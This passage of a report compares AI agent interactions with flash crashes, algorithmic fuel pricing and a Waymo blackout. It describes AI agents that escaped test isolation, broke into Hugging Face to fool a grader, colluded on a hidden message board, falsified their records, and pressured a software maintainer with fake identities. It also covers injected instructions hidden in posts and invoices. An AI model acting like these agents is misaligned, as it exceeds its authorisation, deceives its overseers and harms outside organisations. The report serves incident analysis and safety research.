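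The researchers later tested whether an agent would spread a false accusation against a person. Shapira impersonated Ash's owner and described an invented emergency involving a dangerous man. She told Ash to warn everyone it could and to ask other agents to write about him on Moltbook. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking Shapira about the message. Ash could not post the accusation on Moltbook, but only because the site had temporarily suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

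Another researcher made a cruder attempt, asking an agent to post a fake system update on Moltbook with hidden instructions that would make agents that read it send out their identifiers and spread a false story about lost data. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to post them. It kept refusing when the researcher tried more than a dozen variations, including fake system commands. Ash was much easier to fool with a plain request that seemed to come from its owner, which a filter for suspicious code would not have caught.

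A person started the chain of events in both of Ash's cases. Someone who read only Moltbook would have seen one agent boasting and another accusing it, and could easily have concluded that the agents were behaving this way unprompted. Ash's owner made the same kind of mistake when he took Flux down to stop a loop that a person was keeping going. Posts on a public network are therefore not enough to show how agents influence one another. Researchers would also need the instructions that owners gave their agents and the number of people behind the accounts.

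## Records of automated share trading, fuel pricing and driverless taxis

Older autonomous systems, such as programs that trade shares, set petrol prices or drive taxis, have left much better records than Moltbook. These programs do not hold conversations, but they have operated around one another for years, with real money and in real traffic. Their records show what harm occurred and how long people took to deal with it.

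### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. According to UC Santa Cruz (2016), the fall temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. The staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, published the main official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), almost five months later.

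The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors gain or lose with the S&P 500 share index without owning the shares. It traded only on an electronic exchange run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

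This rule assumes that a busy market can absorb more selling. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's target for the next is 1,800 sales, and if 40,000 change hands, the target is 3,600. But volume can also rise because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The CFTC and SEC found that in 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, because their programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long. This trading raised the volume that the selling program measured but took almost none of its contracts off the market.

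| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls |
| 2:45:28 | Standing offers to buy drop below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange stops trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes after five seconds and the price steadies |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Investors make more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
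| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price |

Hardly any buyers remained when trading paused. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The exchange's existing automatic safeguard for such drops stopped trades for five seconds, during which traders could still place, change or cancel orders.

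In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using data that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These had handled about a third of trading over the previous three days, yet their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. During the fall, longer-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. Most of the excess went to traders who were probably selling the underlying shares at the same time, which would have spread the selling pressure to the share market.

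The high-frequency traders seem to have behaved much as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant overall change in the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices as the market fell. Shortly before the pause, the traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, and the price fell further, but such reversals were normal for them. Someone who had tested these programs on the three previous days would have seen the same pattern of trading and no crash.

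The study covers a small group of accounts and does not claim to identify causes. An earlier version, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), went further and concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

### Disagreement about the cause

The official report emphasised the large sale, but the CME contested this, according to Fortune (2016). Waddell & Reed, the fund company, argued that its trades were only about 1% of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The day's total is a poor comparison because the program sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes to a market whose fastest traders would hold about 4,000.

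How the program sold probably mattered more than how much it sold. The CFTC and SEC reported that the same company had made a similar or larger sale within the previous year. The company combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account for that sale, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the sale took about 20 minutes. But the program sold more contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering, than before it, so its selling alone cannot explain the crash.

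Another explanation involves Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who placed large sell orders he intended to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes supply look larger than it is. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept his orders a few price steps away from the best offer, where they were visible but unlikely to be filled. On 6 May the program modified these orders more than 81,000 times. They made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders on display.

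Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the orders. But his program cancelled its orders at 2:40 Eastern time, about five minutes before the low, and he also admitted manipulating the market on at least 11 other days, none of which produced a comparable crash. In a paper summarised in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin thought it "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash, and blamed existing market conditions and the way the fund company carried out its sale. The trades that Kirilenko and colleagues studied cannot settle whether Sarao caused the crash, because they do not include orders that were never filled.

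*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests that the connection between markets broke down. Traders normally buy the E-mini when it is cheaper than SPY, a fund that follows the same index, and sell SPY at the same time. This lets a seller in one market reach buyers in the other. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices stopped matching across markets just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were also the first to crash. He estimates that the breakdown cost the large seller blamed for the crash between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

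Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and the explanations could all be partly true. None requires a trading program to have malfunctioned. In each, programs reacted to volume, prices or displayed orders that other programs had helped to create. A rule against spoofing would deal with Sarao's orders but would not stop an honest owner from using a badly designed selling program.

### Trading halts and 24 August 2015

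Regulators had some warning before the crash. Themis Trading, a broker, points out that in January 2010 the SEC asked for comments on the structure of the share market. Economists had also shown in theory how a sudden excess of sell orders could overwhelm traders who keep small holdings. But there was still no common system for pausing trading in individual shares.

In May 2010 the chair of the SEC said the agency was working with exchanges on limits to how far a share's price could move before trading paused. The first such pauses began in June. In 2013 exchanges began replacing them with "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

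Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) call 24 August 2015 the first true test of these reforms. They worked for BlackRock, which sells exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on an exchange). Such funds were at the centre of that morning's trouble. Worries about the Chinese economy had spread to other markets. By the opening at 9:30, SPY had fallen more than 5% and the E-mini had reached its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

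Markets Media cites an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in exchange-traded funds that morning, about 85% of all the day's halts. The Trade reports that 327 exchange-traded products were affected. If both figures are right, many products must have stopped trading more than once.

A trading halt in some shares can lead to a halt in a fund that holds them, because traders use the shares' prices to value the fund. Suppose a fund is split equally among ten companies' shares and was worth $100 the evening before. Six of the shares open 5% lower, and the other four are not trading. The fund is worth $97 if those four have not changed in value, but $87 if they are about to open 25% lower. A trader who cannot sell the four shares to offset the risk may offer only $87 for the fund. If nervous investors accept, the fund's price may fall far enough to halt trading in the fund too. Other traders then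 have no current price for the fund and cannot use it to limit their own risk.

Each halt can therefore work as intended and still make trading harder elsewhere. SEC Chair Mary Jo White said that some funds appeared to have traded well below the value of their holdings, Markets Media reports. There were other problems too. The SEC's study drew attention to the New York Stock Exchange's manual opening process, according to The Trade, and the law firm Katten notes that exchanges did not follow a uniform approach. The halts did not start the sell-off, and prices might have fallen further without them. Novick and colleagues say that the market functioned for most of the day.

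SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* records that limit up-limit down was still a pilot scheme at the time. Regulators and exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause. The first pauses were introduced within weeks of the flash crash, but it took nine years and another morning of disrupted trading before the SEC made the scheme permanent in 2019.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

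Petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2020) uses these reports to study the effect of pricing software that became widely available in 2017. The paper provides some of the best evidence on whether real sellers' programs raise prices as simulated ones do.

The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes that it would probably cause. They measured how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to its rivals. If at least two of these measures shifted abruptly at about the same time, they counted the station as having adopted the software. Many of the shifts occurred in mid-2017, soon after the software became widely available.

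Comparing stations before and after adoption could mislead, since an owner might buy software because local competition was changing anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict adoption at each station, because a decision at a brand's headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions in one neighbourhood.

Margins, the difference between a station's selling price and its wholesale cost, rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with local competitors, but did not rise at those without. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by about 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

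Better forecasts of demand or costs do not easily explain this pattern, because they should also help a station that has no rival or whose rival does not use software. In areas where both stations adopted the software, margins began to rise only after about a year, which is consistent with the programs slowly learning that price cuts do not raise profits.

The study's main weakness is that it infers adoption dates. A new manager or a new policy at headquarters could also make a station change prices more often and respond faster. Random mistakes in classifying stations would usually make the effect look smaller. But if some brands changed their whole pricing strategy in 2017, the strategy could have raised margins instead of the software. Using headquarters' decisions to predict adoption would not remove this problem. The study also can't show whether two neighbouring stations bought their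 software from the same supplier, who might have influenced both. Records of purchases and program settings would help distinguish these explanations.

### The law on pricing software

Competition law is easiest to apply when people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring with other sellers to fix prices. He had written a program to keep to the agreed prices. The law is much harder to apply when two fuel stations' programs learn not to undercut each other, because American and European law generally allow competitors to charge similar prices if they set them independently.

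Competitors that use the same supplier's pricing software fall between these cases. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents, could train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old, and would accept a monitor. It did not admit wrongdoing. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same hotel-pricing software, but that claim did not rest on the software pooling the hotels' confidential information.

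New York and California then passed their own laws. New York's law, in force since December 2025, restricts software that coordinates rents among landlords. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing tools that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using these tools as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the prices they recommend.

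These rules mostly apply when sellers use a common tool, share data or have an agreement. The German stations may have done none of these, and the copies of GPT-4, which received each other's prices only through the market, did none of them. If each seller runs its own model and reacts to public prices, customers can pay more without anyone clearly breaking the law. But a broader ban might slow price cuts by stopping sellers from reacting to their competitors' prices.

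### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut across much of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of the city's driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo (2025) explained the stoppages in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but requests rose sharply, and cars waited for answers while traffic built up around them.

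Once staff are at full capacity, a small increase in requests can cause a long queue. In a hypothetical case where staff can answer 60 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer if 50 requests arrive each minute. If 100 arrive, the backlog grows by 40 a minute, so after half an hour 1,200 cars are waiting and a new request takes 20 minutes to answer. A precaution that works for a few cars can therefore fail when the whole fleet needs it.

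The cars stopped together because they ran the same software in the same blackout. Their behaviour was correlated but not strategic, since no car's decision to wait was based on a prediction about another car, and their goals did not conflict. They did affect one another indirectly, by using the same remote staff and blocking the same streets. Testing a single car at a dark junction would not have revealed either effect.

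A smaller version of the problem had occurred in August 2023, when about ten cars belonging to Cruise, a competitor, stopped together in the city's North Beach district. Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network during a music festival. San Francisco officials had also warned state regulators about driverless cars that stopped in the street and obstructed emergency crews. Waymo had adopted its confirmation requests as an early precaution, when it had far fewer cars, and acknowledged after the power cut that it needed to adapt them to its current scale.

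Within three days the company said it was updating the whole fleet to give cars information about power cuts and let them move through dark junctions more decisively. Only another large power cut would fully test whether the update works. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures. The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services, said it was looking into the incident.

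### What carries over to agents that talk and plan

One company controlled all the Waymo cars and could change them. Repairing the share market took years, partly because regulators and many exchanges had to agree on common rules. The German stations had no shared operator that could lower their margins, and no regulator had clear authority over prices that programs had reached independently. The valve buyer and supplier are more like the stations, because each firm can change its own agent but nobody can change both.

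A trading halt would be difficult to copy for agents that negotiate by email. The E-mini pause worked on a single exchange, where a computer could monitor the price and there was a rule for restarting. Email agents have no exchange that can stop them, and there may be no number that shows when a negotiation has started to go wrong. If one channel closes, they may be able to continue on another. But agents that need minutes to exchange messages leave more time for a person to intervene than trading programs do.

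Records of AI agents' interactions might also be poorer. Regulators could trace E-mini trades to individual accounts and put them in order, yet economists still disagree about the crash. Staufer and colleagues found that many AI agents do not reliably identify themselves to websites, so after a failure involving agents from several firms, investigators could have trouble even identifying the agents involved.

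Language could help agents avoid some of these failures. High-frequency traders could not tell the selling program that it was mistaking their trades for real demand, whereas Anthropic's agents with contradictory orders often explained themselves and settled their conflict. But language also gives agents more ways to deceive each other than Sarao had with his fake orders. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game learned to keep prices high sooner than the German software seems to have done, and other agents may too, since a language model's training already covers price wars.

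Agents that ask people for approval could create a backlog of requests, as the taxis did during the power cut. If a supplier's website fails, thousands of purchasing agents built on the same model might all refer the problem to their owners or to a shared support team. Staff might then approve requests without reading them, which would clear the backlog but remove the protection of human review. More capable agents would need less help with ordinary problems, but an unusual event could still make them all ask at once.

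## Incident reports from AI laboratories and testers

AI agents have not been in use long enough to produce records like those for share trading or petrol prices. The most detailed accounts of how they fail together come from developers and testers who investigated incidents. The largest of these investigations concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them.

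### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The table combines the two accounts.

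| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared store of software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents start leaving notes there too |
| By 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. An internal team notices some of this around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test gain administrator control of the store. A security alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue |
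| 4–6 July | The store fails under heavy use. OpenAI discovers the intrusion and replaces the store, which erases the notes |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up a new message board |
| 10–11 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login details exposed online and shares them. Hundreds of agents join an attack |
| 12–13 July | Many of the agents stop running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
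| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, link its agents to the break-in and disclose it |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report on a later lawsuit.

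Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI's scoring included no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that their later efforts did not improve their scores.

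### What the group added

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents left other work to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

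The agents also divided up the work. One with an unusually large budget became a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received tasks that originated with it. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing but from which the rest might learn something. One agent that hesitated went ahead after another argued that the information "saves hundreds". This was collusion, but unlike the sellers who kept prices high, some of these agents gave up their own reward to help the others.

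Some agents treated the group's behaviour as a reason to take part. One recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. They classified 97 as wanting information about the grader and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group.

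Participation among agents active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way in. This timing doesn't show how much the agents influenced one another, because the attack became more promising as it became more popular. Agents might have joined even if they had cared only about their own tasks. Giving new agents the same discovery without telling them what others were doing would help separate the effect of other agents' participation from the effect of the discovery itself.

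The group occasionally restrained its members. One agent considered emailing a researcher for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. At least one agent refused to join the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it.

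### The conditions of the test

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the usual product instructions and the second model that normally reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. It also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. If these results hold up, the same models are much safer when customers use them than they were in the laboratory.

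Missing safeguards only partly explain what happened. OpenAI's general security monitoring was still running, and the alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' first message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance until later. More alerts would have helped only if someone had recognised messages between supposedly isolated agents as a reason to stop the test.

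About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate but never intended to release. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with more time to work were more likely to join the board.

The scoring may have encouraged cheating as well. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an October article from Fortune, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. An agent with an impossible task therefore could not lower its score by trying to cheat.

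The outside investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators took no payment and say that any important removals are marked. They spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They acknowledge that the model made errors, probably described the agents too charitably and could have been deliberately misleading.

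Agents had also falsified the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although the investigators found only small, obvious tests of the method. Regulators studying the flash crash could at least trust the exchange's record of who had traded with whom.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a related problem on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

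| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

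One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had created. Agents in later runs found and used them. AISI had set up the runs as separate trials, but they could affect one another through the public internet. The failures in the nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore not independent, and nine out of 43 is not a reliable failure rate even for this test.

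A similar incident happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator control. Agents can evidently affect one another without running at the same time, so to keep tests separate, testers need to clear out whatever earlier agents left behind as well as end one test before starting the next.

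AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that the people and projects they were targeting were real.

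In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports two readings of these results. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises the human decisions behind them: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggests a problem that is hard to train away. Both can be right, because the tests explain why the agents were attacking anything but not why some moved on to targets that nobody had authorised.

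### Why the reports cannot give a rate

These incidents show that agents under test can coordinate without permission and attack real organisations. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because investigations start from known failures. In the OpenAI incident, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, which gives a rough rate for that one set of tests. But many of those tests had impossible tasks, and nobody has a comparable count for agents in ordinary use.

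The public also sees only some of the incidents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to SGGP, citing NBC News, the complaint alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these figures. If they are right, the public had heard about at most a third of the cases, and those may not be typical.

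Even the available counts are hard to compare. According to Financiarul, Fortune put the number of such incidents across the leading laboratories at over 100. AISI's single test could add 19 to a total like that if each action counts, or 10 if each run counts. AISI treats the test as one incident and says the actions belonged to a few connected patterns of behaviour. A rising total could also reflect more searching, since both OpenAI and AISI began checking their older tests for similar behaviour.

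### Anderson's four lessons

Anderson published four lessons from these incidents on 26 August, the same day as the two detailed reports on the OpenAI agents. He had to rely on what OpenAI had disclosed earlier that month, so readers can partly test his conclusions against the reports.

Anderson argues that safety often does not carry over from individual agents to groups. There is good evidence that the OpenAI group could do more than its members could alone, but weaker evidence that a group of well-behaved agents turned bad. As he acknowledges, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

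A single agent can also cause serious harm. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes one Mythos 5 agent that published a malicious software package during a test. The package ran on 15 real systems. A better test of Anderson's claim would be to give the same OpenAI agents the same tasks with and without a message board, a comparison of a kind that system cards almost never include.

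Anderson also applies the lesson to monitoring. He cites Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage by dividing the work among agents so that each part looked harmless.

The claim that failures correlate has the strongest support. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. Nearly all of them ran the same model, and they shared a software store and a mistaken belief about the grader. But sharing a model was not enough to produce the failure. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, and 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs in the UK test had no unsanctioned actions. This fits Anderson's view that such failures depend on the situation and don't require a hidden goal.

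He goes further and warns that most of the agents working inside a laboratory could suddenly turn against it, perhaps with catastrophic results. He infers this from the incident, and nothing on that scale has happened. His advice to monitor agents with a different family of models has more direct support, because Wijk and colleagues had doubts about relying on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anderson's claim that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals rests mostly on argument, and he calls the evidence from the OpenAI incident mixed. He reasons that an agent with a large goal needs more help, so it will try harder to recruit others, and that the most persistent groups are the most likely to survive attempts to remove them. The OpenAI agents did look for help after getting stuck, and they took increasingly drastic steps. But their goal was still to pass a test, and the coordinator lost interest in Hugging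 Face once the attack seemed unlikely to help them pass.

A message board reappeared after OpenAI erased the first one, and the later reports suggest that this happened because of the model's training rather than because a group of agents had persisted. The July agents started the new board without access to the old messages. According to OpenAI, their model had been trained while agents were using the earlier board, so it may have learned the habit then. If so, erasing the board could not have removed the habit, because it was in the model.

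His remaining lesson is that training agents to cooperate makes it harder to prevent collusion. OpenAI's report gives this some support. The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

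This still does not prove the cause, because the model's persistence and its habit of cheating developed during the same training. Comparing it with a model trained the same way but without the collaboration tool would be much more informative. Anthropic's agents also cooperated without permission in the UK test, and Anderson suspects that Anthropic uses similar training, but he has no confirmation.

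It is also unclear how far developers have to trade one goal against the other. They might be able to train agents to cooperate only through approved channels and to tell a person if they find an unapproved one. The agent that planned to email a researcher dropped the plan because it accepted another agent's objection, so a willingness to listen to peers can sometimes prevent harm. But the same willingness led other agents to join the attack, so training would have to teach agents to tell the two situations apart.

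## What preparation would require, and what has been tried

A company can retrain its own agent or switch it off, but many harmful interactions involve agents that belong to someone else. Its options then depend on how much authority it shares with the other owners. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three governance tiers on this basis. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, agents from several organisations meet under agreed rules, which the organisations may write together or accept from a marketplace. In open environments, no common authority covers the agents.

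### An insurer's claims agent at each tier

Suppose a home insurer uses a claims agent to decide how much to pay. The table shows how the insurer's position changes as the agent deals with more outsiders.

| Tier | Agents that the claims agent meets | Example of a failure | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The insurer's own intake and payment agents | A wrong date leads to a payment that the insurer doesn't owe | The insurer |
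| Federated | Builders' agents in a repair network | A builder starts work that the insurer hasn't approved | Each firm for its own agent, and the network for what passes between them |
| Open | Customers' agents on the public website | An invoice contains hidden instructions to approve the claim | The insurer, for its own agent only |

At first the insurer controls every agent. A storm damages a customer's roof on 27 February, the policy starts on 1 March, and the customer reports the damage on 3 March. The intake agent records 3 March as the date of the damage, so the claims agent approves the claim and the payment agent sends the money.

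Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. A form would stop the claim if the date were missing, but it can't catch a wrong date in the right format. To catch that error, the insurer needs a final check against the customer's original claim. Using a different model for the check helps, but that model may make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

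They also describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. An OpenAI model invented a contact list of 93 people, and a Claude model searching for the list created an empty file with a convincing name. Four agents, from more than one company, took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The mistake would have been easier to spot if the file had included a note of who created it and on what evidence.

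The insurer can also require the payment agent to check its authority before every payment, so that another agent can't obtain money just by asking. The insurer can have staff approve payments, but a person who handles 400 approvals in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each. Adding known errors to the queue would show whether staff still catch them.

Next, the insurer joins a repair network, where its claims agent books work with builders' agents. The claims agent marks a job "authorised" to mean that the builder may inspect the roof, but the builder's agent takes this as permission to replace it. The insurer can correct its own agent but not the builder's, and it can't undo work that has begun. The agreement between the network's members therefore has to define "authorised", and the network's software can make both agents confirm the job and the price before either firm is committed.

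Builders' agents might also exaggerate damage or learn to keep quotes high. The insurer sees only the quotes it receives, whereas the network's operator can compare quotes across all jobs and suspend an agent. But builders profit from high quotes and have little reason to volunteer for monitoring, so the agreement has to require it.

Later, customers start filing claims through agents of their own. These agents are not bound by any agreement, and the insurer may not know they are agents. It can protect itself by treating everything they submit as untrusted and letting its public-facing agent collect documents but not approve claims. This makes the agent safer but much less useful, because staff have to do the rest.

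Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment, but this is only partly true for this insurer, which built a website for people and changed nothing when their agents began using it. The researchers also warn that a firm can wrongly assume it controls the whole system because it expects a human on the other side.

### Testing agents together

Reid and colleagues propose testing a group of agents in an isolated environment, starting with few agents and few permitted actions and adding more as confidence grows. Testers would deliberately corrupt a message or remove an agent to see whether the group contains the fault or spreads it. In some runs, they could also tell the agents that nobody is monitoring them, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agents collude more. When the agents have different owners, an agreement could require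 each owner to bring its agents to a shared test site.

Some evidence suggests that testing agents in groups finds problems that other tests miss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes tests in which Microsoft ran many agents in a network. The tests revealed risks that appear only at the network level, such as false information that grows as agents repeat it and attacks that pass through agents that don't detect them.

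Rival developers have also shared testing tools. Anthropic's Petri uses one AI model to put another in simulated situations, and other models then score the results. Anthropic used it in a joint exercise with OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in its own tests. Letting two companies' agents negotiate with each other is much harder than sharing a tool, because it could reveal commercial secrets. A neutral test site could reduce this risk by running both agents without showing either company how the other's works.

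Thorough testing would require a very large number of runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a pair of agents fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. Testing all 435 pairs of agents in the AI Agent Index this way would take about 130,000 runs, and testing every group of three would take more than a million. Testers would have to concentrate on agents that are likely to meet or could do serious damage together. A firm can build stand-ins for other firms' agents, but the results then depend on how well it guesses what those agents are like.

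Even a careful test can show that agents have a harmful ability but not that they lack it, because an agent may behave differently when it detects a test. Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a few other agents and six months later competes with dozens for the same reservations.

### Identity and reputation

A firm that loses money to someone else's agent needs to know whose agent it was. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider how general capabilities might arise from many specialised agents working together instead of from one powerful system. Pierucci and colleagues report that Tomašev's group wants economies of agents to have identities that nobody can forge, permanent records of activity, and contracts that software enforces. Reid and colleagues add that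 every running copy of an agent needs its own identity, linked to a person or organisation that is accountable for it.

If a reputation system can't link agents to their owners, an owner can easily manufacture a good reputation. Suppose a builder's agent has served 50 customers and satisfied only 10. The builder registers 950 more agents, and each leaves a favourable review. The first agent's approval rate rises from 20% to 96%. If the system can trace the new agents to the builder, it can ignore their reviews.

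Owners already register agents in large numbers. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or about 88 agents per person, though some owners may have gone undetected.

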